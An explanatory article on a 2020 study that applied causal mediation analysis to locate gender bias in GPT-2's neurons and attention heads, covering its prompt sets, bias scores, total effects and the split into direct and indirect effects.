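# Causal mediation analysis of gender bias in the neurons and attention heads of language models

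## What the 2020 study asked, and the parts of GPT-2 it examined

Causal mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics, measures how much of an intervention's effect on an outcome passes through a chosen intermediate variable, called the mediator. In 2020 Jesse Vig, Sebastian Gehrmann, Yonatan Belinkov and four colleagues applied it to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had announced the year before. They wanted to know which of the model's internal parts carry gender bias from a prompt to the predicted next word.

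*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the prompt "The nurse said that" as its running example. In its worked calculation, GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 22% to "she" as the next word and about 3% to "he". The prompt doesn't specify the nurse's sex, so the gap matches a stereotype about nurses. The gap must arise in the calculations between the input "nurse" and the output probabilities, and anyone with a copy of the model can inspect and change those calculations.

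### How GPT-2 gets from a prompt to a next word

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word of a text, given all the words before it (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The training text came from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 actually works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). "Nurse" and the other words of the prompt are each a single token, so this section refers to tokens as words.

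GPT-2 begins by looking up each word in a table of word embeddings. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) learned during training, and in the smallest version of GPT-2 it has 768 numbers. The model adds a second vector that depends on the word's position in the text. The four-word prompt is now four vectors, one per position, and almost every later step adds something to them. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture in these terms, and the formulas below follow it.

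The additions happen layer by layer. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, often called a feed-forward network.

An attention head moves information between word positions. At position $i$ the head compares the vector there with the vectors at position $i$ and every earlier position, and converts the comparisons into attention weights $a_{i,j}$. Each weight is the share of the head's attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the shares add up to 1. The head then computes

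$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W$ is a matrix, particular to that head, that training has fixed. GPT-2 adds the result to the vector at position $i$. The weights settle which positions the head draws on, and the matrix settles what it takes from them. If some head at "that" gives 0.6 of its attention to "nurse", then most of what it adds at "that" is a transformed copy of the vector at "nurse". The traffic runs only forwards. The position of "nurse" can receive something from "The", and nothing from "said".

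The MLP layer takes over once the heads have made their additions. It processes each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function $g$ to every number in the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome back:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + g(x_i W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

(GPT-2 also rescales each vector before a head or an MLP layer reads it. The formulas leave that step out.)

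After the last layer, GPT-2 takes the vector at the final position (here, that of "that") and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score for each of the 50,257 tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The 22% for "she" and the 3% for "he" are two of these probabilities.

GPT-2 predicts the pronoun from the vector at "that". The embedding of "that" is the same whether the sentence is about a nurse or a carpenter, and MLP layers do not move information between positions. So any influence of "nurse" on the choice between "she" and "he" has to start in the vector at "nurse" and travel to "that" through attention heads, perhaps by way of "said". The obvious places to look are therefore the activations at the profession word and the attention heads. Vig and colleagues examined both, although for the heads they switched to longer sentences in which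 a pronoun could refer to either of two people.

GPT-2 comes in four sizes. The vector lengths in the table come from Radford and colleagues, and the head counts from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), the longer account of the same study.

| Version | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Numbers in each word vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
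| small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 |
| medium | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 |
| large | 36 | 20 | 720 | 1,280 |
| xl | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

The study also used a compressed version, GPT2-distil, with six layers of twelve heads. Most of the study's detailed results are for GPT2-small. Heads are named by layer and head number, both counted from 0, so 5-10 is head 10 in layer 5.

Vig and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a word's vector at a given layer. Counting the embedding as layer 0, the small model has 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons at each word position. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the term for the numbers inside an MLP layer just after the non-linear function $g$, and most later work does the same. A reason for this stricter usage is that $g$ acts on each of those numbers separately, so a single one is more likely to mean something by itself. A coordinate from elsewhere in the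 network may be an arbitrary slice of a pattern that spreads over many coordinates. A result about "neurons" from 2020 and one from 2024 may therefore concern different objects.

### Why probes and behavioural tests were not enough

In the years before 2020, researchers often studied the insides of language models with a probing classifier, or probe. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict some property of the text from an internal vector. To study gender in GPT-2, a researcher might collect the layer-6 vectors for a few hundred professions, label each profession with the gender people associate with it, and train a probe on most of the list. If the probe labels the remaining professions correctly, the association is present in layer 6.

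Vig and colleagues point out that a vector may contain information by coincidence, or because of a shared cause, without the model using it. Suppose twenty coordinates at layer 6 encode the stereotype about nurses, and no later head or MLP layer responds to them. A probe would find the stereotype there with perfect accuracy, but erasing the coordinates would leave the probability of "she" at 22%.

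Another weakness of probes is that they are themselves trained, so it is hard to tell how much of a probe's success reflects what the language model had learned and how much reflects the probe's own training. John Hewitt and Percy Liang raised this problem in 2019. The same year, Maria Barrett and colleagues found that classifiers for detecting bias in learned representations relied on spurious correlations in their training data and failed on new data.

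In a behavioural test, by contrast, the researcher writes test sentences, feeds them to the model and compares the outputs. The figures of 22% and 3% are a behavioural result. They measure the prediction itself, so they aren't open to the objection that the model doesn't use the information. But a behavioural test can't distinguish between two models that produce the same probabilities through different internal computations. Saliency methods, which score each input word by its influence on the output, would presumably single out "nurse" in the example, but they too typically ignore the model's internal structure.

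Vig and colleagues wanted to study a model's structure and behaviour together, by changing one internal part, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the prediction changed. They used gender bias as their test case, partly because earlier work suggested that models capture gender in specific places, for instance in a subspace of the word vectors. They expected the same procedure to work for other biases, such as racial or ethnic bias.

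### The drug, the aspirin and the neuron

The idea of splitting an effect by the route it takes is decades older than language models. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, formally defined direct and indirect effects in 2001. *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019) notes that he built on work on the problem that James Robins and Sander Greenland published in 1992.

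In his 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl gives the example of a drug that treats a disease but also gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Comparing patients who took the drug with patients who did not would combine the drug's direct effect with its effect through aspirin. Pearl imagines a manufacturer who is considering removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work.

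Pearl argues that the right comparison gives each patient the drug but keeps that patient's aspirin intake at the level it would have had without the drug. This matches the manufacturer's plan, which would stop the drug from causing headaches but leave people's other reasons for taking aspirin unchanged. Holding everyone's aspirin intake at the same level would describe the wrong population, because people take different amounts, and whatever makes them differ may also change how well the drug works for them. Pearl calls the result the natural direct effect. Its counterpart, the natural indirect effect, measures the drug's effect through aspirin.

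Vig and colleagues apply the drug example to GPT-2. The drug corresponds to an edit to the text, such as changing "nurse" to "man". The aspirin corresponds to a component of GPT-2, either a neuron or an attention head. Recovery corresponds to the bias score, which in the nurse example is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The edit affects the score both by changing the component's value and by routes that bypass the component.

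Pearl's objection to a uniform aspirin dose also applies to neurons. A given neuron takes different values for "nurse", "doctor" and "baker", and much of that variation may have nothing to do with gender. Setting the neuron to zero for every prompt would remove all of that variation. The natural effects remove or insert only the change that the edit produces in that neuron for that prompt. In 2019, Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie had tried to apply mediation analysis to black-box models, measuring total effects and the uniform-dose kind of direct effect. Vig and colleagues consider the natural versions crucial for studying internal components.

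Mediation is easier to measure in language models than in patients. Nobody can give a man the drug and also observe how much aspirin he would have taken that week without it, so medical statisticians have to estimate such quantities under assumptions. With GPT-2, a researcher can run the model on "The man said that", store the neuron's value, run the model again on "The nurse said that", and overwrite the neuron with the stored value. Later papers mostly call this operation activation patching, and Ferrando and colleagues list causal mediation analysis as another name for it.

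Unlike the drug example, which has one mediator, GPT-2 has thousands, many of which feed into others. When the mediator is a single neuron, the "direct" effect is therefore the input's effect on the output by every route that bypasses that neuron, including routes through all the other neurons and heads.

### How the study appeared, and what it claimed

The study had seven authors. Vig was at Salesforce Research and had done the work at the Palo Alto Research Center. Gehrmann, Belinkov, Sharon Qian, Yaron Singer and Stuart Shieber were at Harvard, and Daniel Nevo was at Tel Aviv University. They posted a preprint in April 2020 and a longer article in November. They presented the conference paper on 8 December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, as a spotlight talk with a poster.

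The longer article covers several things that the NeurIPS paper omits or only mentions briefly. It measures how components interact, and it presents the split of the total effect into direct and indirect parts as a separate result. It repeats some of the experiments on five more models. Transformer-XL and XLNet are autoregressive models like GPT-2, while BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa are masked models, which fill in a blank using the words on both sides. The article also scores bias in other ways, including the difference between the two probabilities and two distance measures from research on fair classification.

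In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig and colleagues describe gender bias in GPT-2 as sparse, synergistic and decomposable. They call it sparse because much of the effect passes through relatively few components. They call it synergistic because some components amplify one another's effects when they act together, though others work more or less independently and capture different aspects of the bias. They call it decomposable because the direct and indirect effects add up to roughly the total effect. This surprised them because they would expect it of a linear model, and GPT-2 is nonlinear.

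The NeurIPS paper emphasizes sparsity. It briefly reports the additivity as an observation about the strongest heads and does not claim synergy.

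## Choosing prompts and a bias score, and measuring the total effect

Mediation analysis splits a total effect into parts, so Vig and colleagues first had to define and measure that effect. They chose prompts, an edit that changes the gender information in each prompt, and a score for GPT-2's response. These choices strongly affect the result. For GPT2-small, the average total effect is 0.02 on one set of prompts and 112 on another.

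### The Professions prompts

For the neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues put 169 professions into 17 templates, which gives 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and "The doctor ate because". Eleven templates end in "because" and match the openings of sentences in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), for example "The [occupation] ate because he was hungry". The templates stop before the pronoun so that GPT-2 has to predict it. Vig and colleagues added the other six templates, which end in "that", to vary the wording.

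The professions come from a list that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016. Crowdworkers had given each word two ratings from −1 to 1, one for how strongly its definition implies a gender, as with "actress", and one for how strongly stereotypes do, as with "nurse". The study kept only words that are a single token in GPT-2. It excluded words like "actress", "nun" and "policeman" from the total effect because their gender is part of their definition.

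The text edit for this set, set-gender, replaces the profession with a word of the gender opposite to the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". To check that the templates work, Vig and colleagues put "woman" and "man" into each of them. After "woman", "she" was between 2.5 and 45.1 times as likely as "he". After "man", "he" was between 3.0 and 55.4 times as likely as "she". All 17 templates therefore favor the expected pronoun, but the ratio varies about eighteenfold with the wording alone.

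### The WinoBias and Winogender prompts

For the attention heads, the study adapted two tests of coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced WinoBias in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. It has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation and then uses a pronoun for one of them. Zhao and colleagues used US labour statistics to decide which gender counts as stereotypical for each occupation (90% of nurses were women, and 22% of farmers). They then tested three coreference systems on the sentences. On average, the systems scored 21.1 points higher on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 100, when the right answer matched the stereotype.

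Vig and colleagues turned these sentences into a prediction task by cutting them off after the pronoun. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" makes "she" the nurse, which is the stereotypical reading, and "was screaming" makes "she" the farmer. The text edit, swap-gender, changes "she" to "he". They used only the WinoBias sentences whose grammar doesn't show whom the pronoun refers to (called Type 1 in the dataset), and only those where the pronoun comes just before the two continuations diverge. That left 160 examples from the development half of WinoBias and 130 from the test half. Each example consists of four sentences, which combine two pronouns with two continuations.

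Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently built Winogender, in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Winogender has 720 sentences covering 60 occupations, and each sentence pairs an occupation with another participant. "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she" can continue with "knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic, or "was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. The edit again changes "she" to "he". In 2020, 44 of the 60 possible examples fitted the format.

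No gender statistics are published for participants such as passengers, so Vig and colleagues assume that the participant's stereotype is the opposite of the occupation's. This makes Winogender's labels less reliable than those of WinoBias. The occupations' labels also depend on the source. Rudinger and colleagues report that 38.5% of US managers were women, but that only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" in a large collection of web text were female. In their 2020 study, Vig and colleagues scored Winogender once with labour statistics and once with the text counts.

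### The score, worked through for the nurse

The bias score of a prompt $u$ is

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical continuation} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical continuation} \mid u)}$$

A score below 1 means that GPT-2 favours the stereotype, and a score above 1 means the opposite. Vig and colleagues treat a score of exactly 1 as unbiased. The total effect is the proportional change in this score when the edit is made to the prompt:

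$$\text{TE}(u) = \frac{y_{\text{edited}}(u)}{y_{\text{original}}(u)} - 1$$

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the score is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures are 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", and the score is about 13.1. The total effect is therefore

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

(Without intermediate rounding, it would be 93.8.) For a male-typed profession the roles reverse, and $y$ is the probability of "she" divided by that of "he". The total effect for a prompt set is the unweighted average of the total effects for its prompts.

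The same formula applies to WinoBias and Winogender. A total effect of 0.25 on the nurse-and-farmer example would mean that changing "she" to "he" raises the ratio of "was screaming" to "was caring" by a quarter. One phrase may be more likely than the other under GPT-2 regardless of the pronoun, but this difference cancels as long as it multiplies both scores equally. A negative total effect means the swap moved the predictions against the stereotype.

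For a continuation of several words, the study uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which makes effects look smaller. Both continuations in the example begin with "was", so that word cancels. If "screaming" and "caring" are one token each, the score is the square root of the ratio of their probabilities, and a fourfold change in that ratio would only double the score.

### The total effects, before and after filtering

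Vig and colleagues measured five trained versions of GPT-2 and a copy of GPT2-small with random weights. The WinoBias figures below are for the development examples, and the Winogender figures use labour statistics.

| Version | WinoBias, all | WinoBias, filtered | Winogender, all | Winogender, filtered | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, random weights | – | 0.066 | – | 0.045 | 0.117 |
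| distil | 0.012 | 0.118 | 0.005 | 0.081 | 130.9 |
| small | 0.115 | 0.249 | 0.020 | 0.103 | 112.3 |
| medium | 0.474 | 0.774 | 0.128 | 0.322 | 115.9 |
| large | 0.427 | 0.751 | 0.173 | 0.364 | 96.9 |
| xl | 0.660 | 1.049 | 0.168 | 0.342 | 225.2 |

The study's main results on heads come from the filtered sets. For each version of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues removed every example with a negative total effect, then the bottom quarter of those with a positive one. Filtering makes sense before looking for mediators, since an example with no effect has nothing to mediate, but it makes the results a poor measure of how biased a model is. It more than doubles the WinoBias figure for GPT2-small, from 0.115 to 0.249, and raises the figure for GPT2-distil about tenfold, from 0.012 to 0.118.

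Any model would have a positive average after such a filter, even if its responses to the swap were pure noise. That is presumably why the random model has a total effect of 0.066 on WinoBias. The authors take the random model's small effects as a sign that training causes the bias, and the gap on Professions (0.117 against 112.3) is strong evidence for this. But on filtered WinoBias, GPT2-distil's total effect is less than twice the random model's.

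The number of examples that survive the filter also shows that the larger versions respond to the stereotype on WinoBias, while the smallest hardly does. The filter kept 61 of 160 examples for GPT2-distil. If those are three quarters of the examples with a positive effect, about 81 had one, so the swap moved GPT2-distil in the stereotypical direction about half the time, as expected by chance. The same arithmetic gives about 116 of 160 for GPT2-small and about 135 for GPT2-xl.

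### Are larger models more biased?

Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, and they suggest that a model that imitates its training text more accurately also picks up more of its biases. The WinoBias results support the conclusion about size fairly well. Across all 160 examples, the total effect rises nearly sixfold from small to xl, although large is slightly below medium. On Winogender, most of the rise happens between small and medium, and the effect then levels off. Filtering inflates the effects but doesn't create the upward trend, which is steeper in the unfiltered data.

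The results on Professions don't fit the claim that total effect grows with model size. GPT2-distil, the smallest version, has the second-highest total effect, and GPT2-large has the lowest. Only the increase at GPT2-xl agrees with the claim. A NeurIPS reviewer of Vig and colleagues' paper asked why Professions didn't follow the other two datasets. The published paper says the total effect on Professions is not well correlated with size, but it keeps the general claim.

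Vig and colleagues report that larger variants of a model generally have larger total effects, but the results for the other model families in their longer article are mixed. In their summary figures for WinoBias, the total effect rises from 0.240 in the base version of BERT to 0.303 in the large version, and from 0.457 to 1.033 for RoBERTa. On Professions, it falls from 3.7 to 1.8 for BERT and from 29.6 to 1.8 for RoBERTa. Even the WinoBias trend depends on how one scores a phrase in a masked model, and there's no single obvious way to do that. Under one of the six methods they tried, RoBERTa's total effect is 0.812 for the base version and 0.402 for the large one.

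Later work suggests that "more biased" is too coarse a description. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) counted pronoun mistakes in three families of models. Larger models made fewer gender errors, but a larger share of those errors followed the stereotype, so they look better than smaller models on error count and worse on the ratio of stereotypical to anti-stereotypical errors. The 2020 total effect instead measures how strongly predictions respond to a change of gender, whether or not they are wrong. The safest reading of the size claim is that the gender of a pronoun more strongly influences which person it is linked to in bigger versions of GPT-2.

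### Do the effects follow outside measures of stereotype?

If the total effect measures a social stereotype, it should be larger for professions that people rate as more gendered. On Professions, Vig and colleagues found correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 between the logarithm of the total effect and the sum of the crowdworkers' two ratings. On WinoBias and Winogender, they found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.26 between the logarithm of the total effect and the gap in stereotype between the two people in the sentence.

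The authors call the Professions correlations moderate and take them as evidence that GPT-2 has captured the expected biases. That seems fair, but a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the effects, and one of 0.26 for about 7%. Other factors must explain most of the variation in effects among the WinoBias examples. The authors mention the small number of examples and the complexity of the sentences as possible reasons.

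### A few prompts can dominate the average

The total effects for Professions are hundreds of times larger than those for WinoBias, and the authors warn against comparing the two sets. They attribute the difference to the profession word itself, a more explicit source of bias than a relation between a pronoun and two people. The way the score is calculated also contributes to the difference.

Take "The nurse said that" and "The dancer said that". Set-gender turns both into "The man said that", with the same edited score of 13.1. So any difference between the two total effects comes entirely from the starting scores, by which the formula divides. Suppose three female-typed professions start at 0.5, 0.14 and 0.01. Their total effects are about 25, 93 and 1,309. The average is 476, and the third profession contributes over 90% of it. (A profession that started at exactly 1 would still get 12.1,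 so a large total effect isn't by itself a measure of stereotyping.)

Vig and colleagues sensibly divide by the starting score, because raw scores vary enormously between prompts. But the average of the resulting ratios depends heavily on prompts for which GPT-2 gives the anti-stereotypical pronoun almost no probability. A few such prompts could determine whether one version of GPT-2 ranks above another on Professions, which may be why there is no clear trend with model size on that set. Averaging logarithms would have reduced the influence of these prompts, but Vig and colleagues took logarithms for the correlations and not for the total effects.

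In GPT2-small, the total effect averages 129.36 for female-typed professions and 15.16 for male-typed ones. The article suggests that female-typed professions carry stronger stereotypes, which would reflect a society that sees women's work more narrowly.

The two column headings may be swapped, though. The overall average of 112.28 should be a weighted mean of the two figures, which requires about 85% of the prompts to belong to the column headed "female". The same calculation gives about 82% for the other four trained versions. Yet the article's list, without the words that are gendered by definition, contains 122 male-typed professions and 26 female-typed ones, which is 82% male. If the headings are swapped, the huge effects belong to words like "mechanic" and "footballer", after which GPT-2 might well give "she" a probability close to zero. These numbers would then not support the suggestion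 about women's professions.

### Replacing the profession with "person"

Vig and colleagues also tried a gender-neutral version of set-gender, replacing the profession with "person" and measuring the probability of "they" relative to "he". The total effects on Professions were 8.3 for GPT2-distil, 7.5 for small, 9.6 for medium and 12.5 for large, with standard deviations below 10. These effects are much smaller than those for "man" and "woman", and they vary much less across models.

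The authors attribute this mostly to a low and steady starting probability for "they". After "The X said that" in GPT2-distil, the probability of "they" ranges from 0.2% to 4.2% across professions, while that of "he" ranges from 1.1% to 31.8%. "They" varies less in percentage points, but the total effect is based on ratios, and the ranges are closer by that measure, at 21-fold for "they" and 29-fold for "he". It may matter as much that "person" is a weaker cue for "they" than "man" is for "he".

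Also, "they" might not refer to the person. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", it could mean the accountant's clients. The study could not separate this plural use from the singular one, so it reports the totals for "they" separately.

It's also unclear what counts as unbiased when "they" is included. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the submission by Vig and colleagues did not define bias. A score of 1 is a working definition of unbiased for two pronouns, but with three, an unbiased model could give each pronoun equal probability, give "they" as much as "he" and "she" together, or always use "they" unless the person's own preference is known. Vig and colleagues mention all of these positions in a footnote to the published paper and don't choose between them.

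### Three other ways to score the same predictions

To find out how much their results depended on the ratio, Vig and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis with three other scores. Each first rescales the two continuations' probabilities to add up to 1. For the nurse, this gives "he" 0.12 and "she" 0.88 before the edit to "man", and "he" 0.93 and "she" 0.07 after it. $P$ denotes the rescaled probabilities before the edit, and $Q$ denotes those after it.

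- The normalised difference subtracts the stereotypical probability from the anti-stereotypical one, and the effect is the change in this difference. For the nurse it goes from −0.76 to 0.86, an effect of 1.62.
- The total variation distance is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$, where $a$ runs over the two continuations. For the nurse it is 0.81.
- The relative $\ell_\infty$ metric takes whichever continuation changed by the larger factor and gives the logarithm of that factor. "She" fell by a factor of about 12.4, so the result is 2.52.

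No single prompt can dominate an average of the normalised difference or the total variation distance, because the first can't change by more than 2 and the second can't exceed 1. The relative $\ell_\infty$ metric has no upper limit, but the logarithm compresses large values. The total variation distance and the relative $\ell_\infty$ metric are both distances, so they don't show whether the predictions moved with the stereotype or against it.

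On the filtered WinoBias examples the averages come out as follows.

| Score | distil | small | medium | large | xl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratio | 0.118 | 0.249 | 0.774 | 0.751 | 1.049 |
| Relative $\ell_\infty$ | 0.105 | 0.183 | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.446 |
| Normalised difference | 0.045 | 0.079 | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.205 |
| Total variation | 0.358 | 0.405 | 0.438 | 0.425 | 0.456 |

All four scores give GPT2-distil the smallest effect and GPT2-xl the largest, with GPT2-medium and GPT2-large close together, but the size of the trend depends on the score. GPT2-xl has nearly nine times the effect of GPT2-distil by the original score, and between four and five times by the relative $\ell_\infty$ metric or the normalised difference.

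The total variation row looks wrong. With only two continuations, the total variation distance must be exactly half the size of the change in the normalised difference, as it is for the nurse. For GPT2-distil that would be about 0.02, but the article gives 0.358. The authors note that this score's values are on a different level, but that can't explain the gap, so the row probably comes from a calculation that doesn't follow the definition.

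Vig and colleagues saw less absolute sparsity when they applied the alternative scores to individual heads and neurons. The weaker components had effects further from zero, although the leading ones still stood out. The published total effects under these scores cover WinoBias and Winogender but not Professions, where the original score is most extreme and a comparison would have been most useful.

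### What short templates leave out

Another NeurIPS reviewer of Vig and colleagues' paper objected that the prompts test bias only at the level of single words. GPT-2 receives the opening of a sentence, and the analysis measures only how the profession affects the next word. Verbs such as "cry" and "drive" may also have gender associations. The reviewer proposed harder cases, including "The nurse cried when he started cooking dinner at home", and doubted that findings from simple templates would apply to them.

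The objection is right about Professions. The verb stays the same when "nurse" becomes "man", so if "cried" makes "she" more likely by the same factor in both prompts, its influence cancels out of the total effect. This helps isolate the profession, but it also means the total effects don't show how much the verb matters. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) has since looked at other words in the sentence. In GPT2-xl, occupation was the main source of bias, but the gender ratio also changed when the emphasis moved to the verb or the object noun. The objection applies less to WinoBias and Winogender, because GPT-2 needs the rest of the sentence to connect "caring" with the nurse and "screaming" with the farmer.

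The wording of a prompt matters even when the question is only about occupations. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) compared templates with sentences from real text, using GPT-2 versions from distil to large. The models' highest probability, averaged over templates, was between 0.27 and 0.29 for every version, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 between templates. Changing the template made more difference than changing the size of the model. The paper warns against ranking templates and natural sentences as tests of bias.

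Vig and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They write that a limited set of templates cannot cover every form of gender bias, and that their main experiments treat gender as binary. Besides leaving people out, a test with only "he" and "she" can't show how a system handles other pronouns. *WinoPron* (2024), a revision of Winogender with more kinds of pronoun, found that coreference systems do worse on the less common ones. Rudinger and colleagues had already cautioned that Winogender can demonstrate bias in a system but can't prove its absence. The 2020 prompts are also all in English, and Vig and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for other languages.

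## Splitting the total effect into direct and indirect effects

Changing "nurse" to "man" multiplies GPT-2's bias score by about 94, and the total effect of 92.6 covers every route from the profession word to the pronoun. To measure how much of that effect passes through one neuron or attention head, Vig and colleagues vary the prompt and the component's value separately. The prompt can be the original or the edited one, and the component can take its value from either. Each of the four combinations has its own bias score.

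### Four runs of the model

In the symbols below, the first index refers to the prompt and the second to the mediator, where 0 means the original version and 1 means the edited version. The procedure for a neuron at the profession word is as follows.

1. Run GPT-2 on "The nurse said that". Record the bias score $y_{00}$ and store the neuron's value.
2. Run GPT-2 on "The man said that". Record $y_{11}$ and store the neuron's value there.
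3. Run "The nurse said that" again, but overwrite the neuron with its value from "man". Record $y_{01}$.
4. Run "The man said that" again, but overwrite the neuron with its value from "nurse". Record $y_{10}$.

Runs 1 and 2 give the total effect (TE), as before. Run 3 gives the natural indirect effect (NIE), and run 4 gives the natural direct effect (NDE):

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{y_{01}}{y_{00}} - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{NDE} = \frac{y_{10}}{y_{00}} - 1$$

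For a set of prompts, Vig and colleagues average each effect over the prompts, as they do with the total effect.

The natural indirect effect (NIE) measures how much the prediction changes when the prompt still contains "nurse" but this neuron is set to the value it would have if the word were "man". If the NIE is zero, changing the neuron alone doesn't affect the prediction, even if a probe could accurately read gender from it. The natural direct effect (NDE) measures how much the prediction changes when the prompt contains "man" but the neuron keeps its value from the "nurse" prompt. If the NDE is close to the total effect, replacing "nurse" with "man" changes GPT-2's prediction by about the same amount whether or not this neuron changes.

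After each overwrite, GPT-2 recalculates everything that depends on the neuron. Vig and colleagues describe the NIE as keeping "everything else" at its original value, but this can only apply to the prompt and to components that don't depend on the neuron. If the later attention heads also kept their original outputs, a change at "nurse" could not reach the position of "that".

For attention heads, the two prompts end in "because she" and "because he", and the mediator is the head's set of attention weights. The swap changes how much attention the head gives to each word but doesn't replace the vectors the head copies from those words.

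The procedure is easiest when the two prompts line up token for token. "Nurse" and "man" are one token each, so a value stored at "man" can be inserted at "nurse" in the other prompt. If GPT-2 split a profession into three tokens, no single position would correspond to "man".

Runs 1 and 2 can be reused for every component, but each component needs its own runs 3 and 4. GPT2-small has 9,984 neurons at the profession word, so computing their indirect effects on all 2,873 Professions prompts takes about 29 million runs. The fourth NeurIPS reviewer of Vig and colleagues' paper called this kind of analysis computationally demanding, especially for interactions between neurons. Each prompt has nearly 50 million pairs of neurons to test.

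The attention heads of GPT2-small have much larger direct effects than indirect ones. This is expected because the direct effect measured for a single head includes everything that passes through the other 143.

### The part that belongs to neither effect

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Subtracting both from it gives

$$\text{TE} - \text{NDE} - \text{NIE} = \left(\frac{y_{11}}{y_{00}} - 1\right) - \left(\frac{y_{10}}{y_{00}} - 1\right) - \left(\frac{y_{01}}{y_{00}} - 1\right) = \frac{y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}}{y_{00}}$$

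This remainder is the interaction, so TE = NDE + NIE + interaction holds exactly for any model and any mediator. Its numerator also equals $(y_{11} - y_{10}) - (y_{01} - y_{00})$, the effect of swapping the neuron under the edited prompt minus the effect of the same swap under the original prompt.

In this example, the scores of 0.14 and 13.1 are the real ones for the nurse prompt, and the other two are made up for a hypothetical neuron.

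| Prompt | Neuron's value from "nurse" | Neuron's value from "man" |
|---|---|---|
| "The nurse said that" | $y_{00}$ = 0.14 | $y_{01}$ = 0.20 |
| "The man said that" | $y_{10}$ = 9.8 | $y_{11}$ = 13.1 |

The natural direct effect (NDE) is 9.8/0.14 − 1 = 69, and the natural indirect effect (NIE) is 0.20/0.14 − 1 ≈ 0.43. The interaction is (13.1 − 9.8 − 0.20 + 0.14)/0.14 ≈ 23.1, and the three add up to the total effect of 92.6.

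This neuron's indirect effect, measured while the rest of the model still corresponds to "nurse", is 0.43, less than half a percent of the total effect. But restoring the neuron's original value in the edited prompt, where the rest of the model corresponds to "man", lowers the score from 13.1 to 9.8, a drop of a quarter. Both results are correct, because the neuron's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

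Statisticians have a way of splitting the total into two parts with nothing left over. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, write it as the direct effect under one condition plus the indirect effect under the other. In the example there are two ways to do this:

$$92.6 = \underbrace{\frac{9.8 - 0.14}{0.14}}_{69} + \underbrace{\frac{13.1 - 9.8}{0.14}}_{23.6} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 92.6 = \underbrace{\frac{13.1 - 0.20}{0.14}}_{92.1} + \underbrace{\frac{0.20 - 0.14}{0.14}}_{0.43}$$

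The neuron's share of the total is about 25% by one split and 0.5% by the other, and neither split is mathematically preferable. Judea Pearl proved an equivalent result in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, here from "man" back to "nurse". In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

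In *Multiple Mediators*, De Stavola (2014) calls the version of each effect that excludes the interaction "pure" and the version that includes it "total". Each of the two exact splits pairs a pure effect with a total one. The NDE and NIE in the 2020 study are both pure, so the interaction remains as a separate term. De Stavola, following Tyler VanderWeele, calls this term the mediated interaction.

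*A Unification of Mediation and Interaction* (VanderWeele, 2014) divides the total effect into four parts. It keeps the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction, and splits the direct effect in two. The first part of the direct effect is the effect the treatment would have if the mediator were fixed at the same reference level for everyone. The second arises because people's untreated level of the mediator differs from that reference level. For a neuron with a reference level of zero, the second part equals the amount by which the direct effect would change if a researcher set the neuron to zero instead of keeping its original value.

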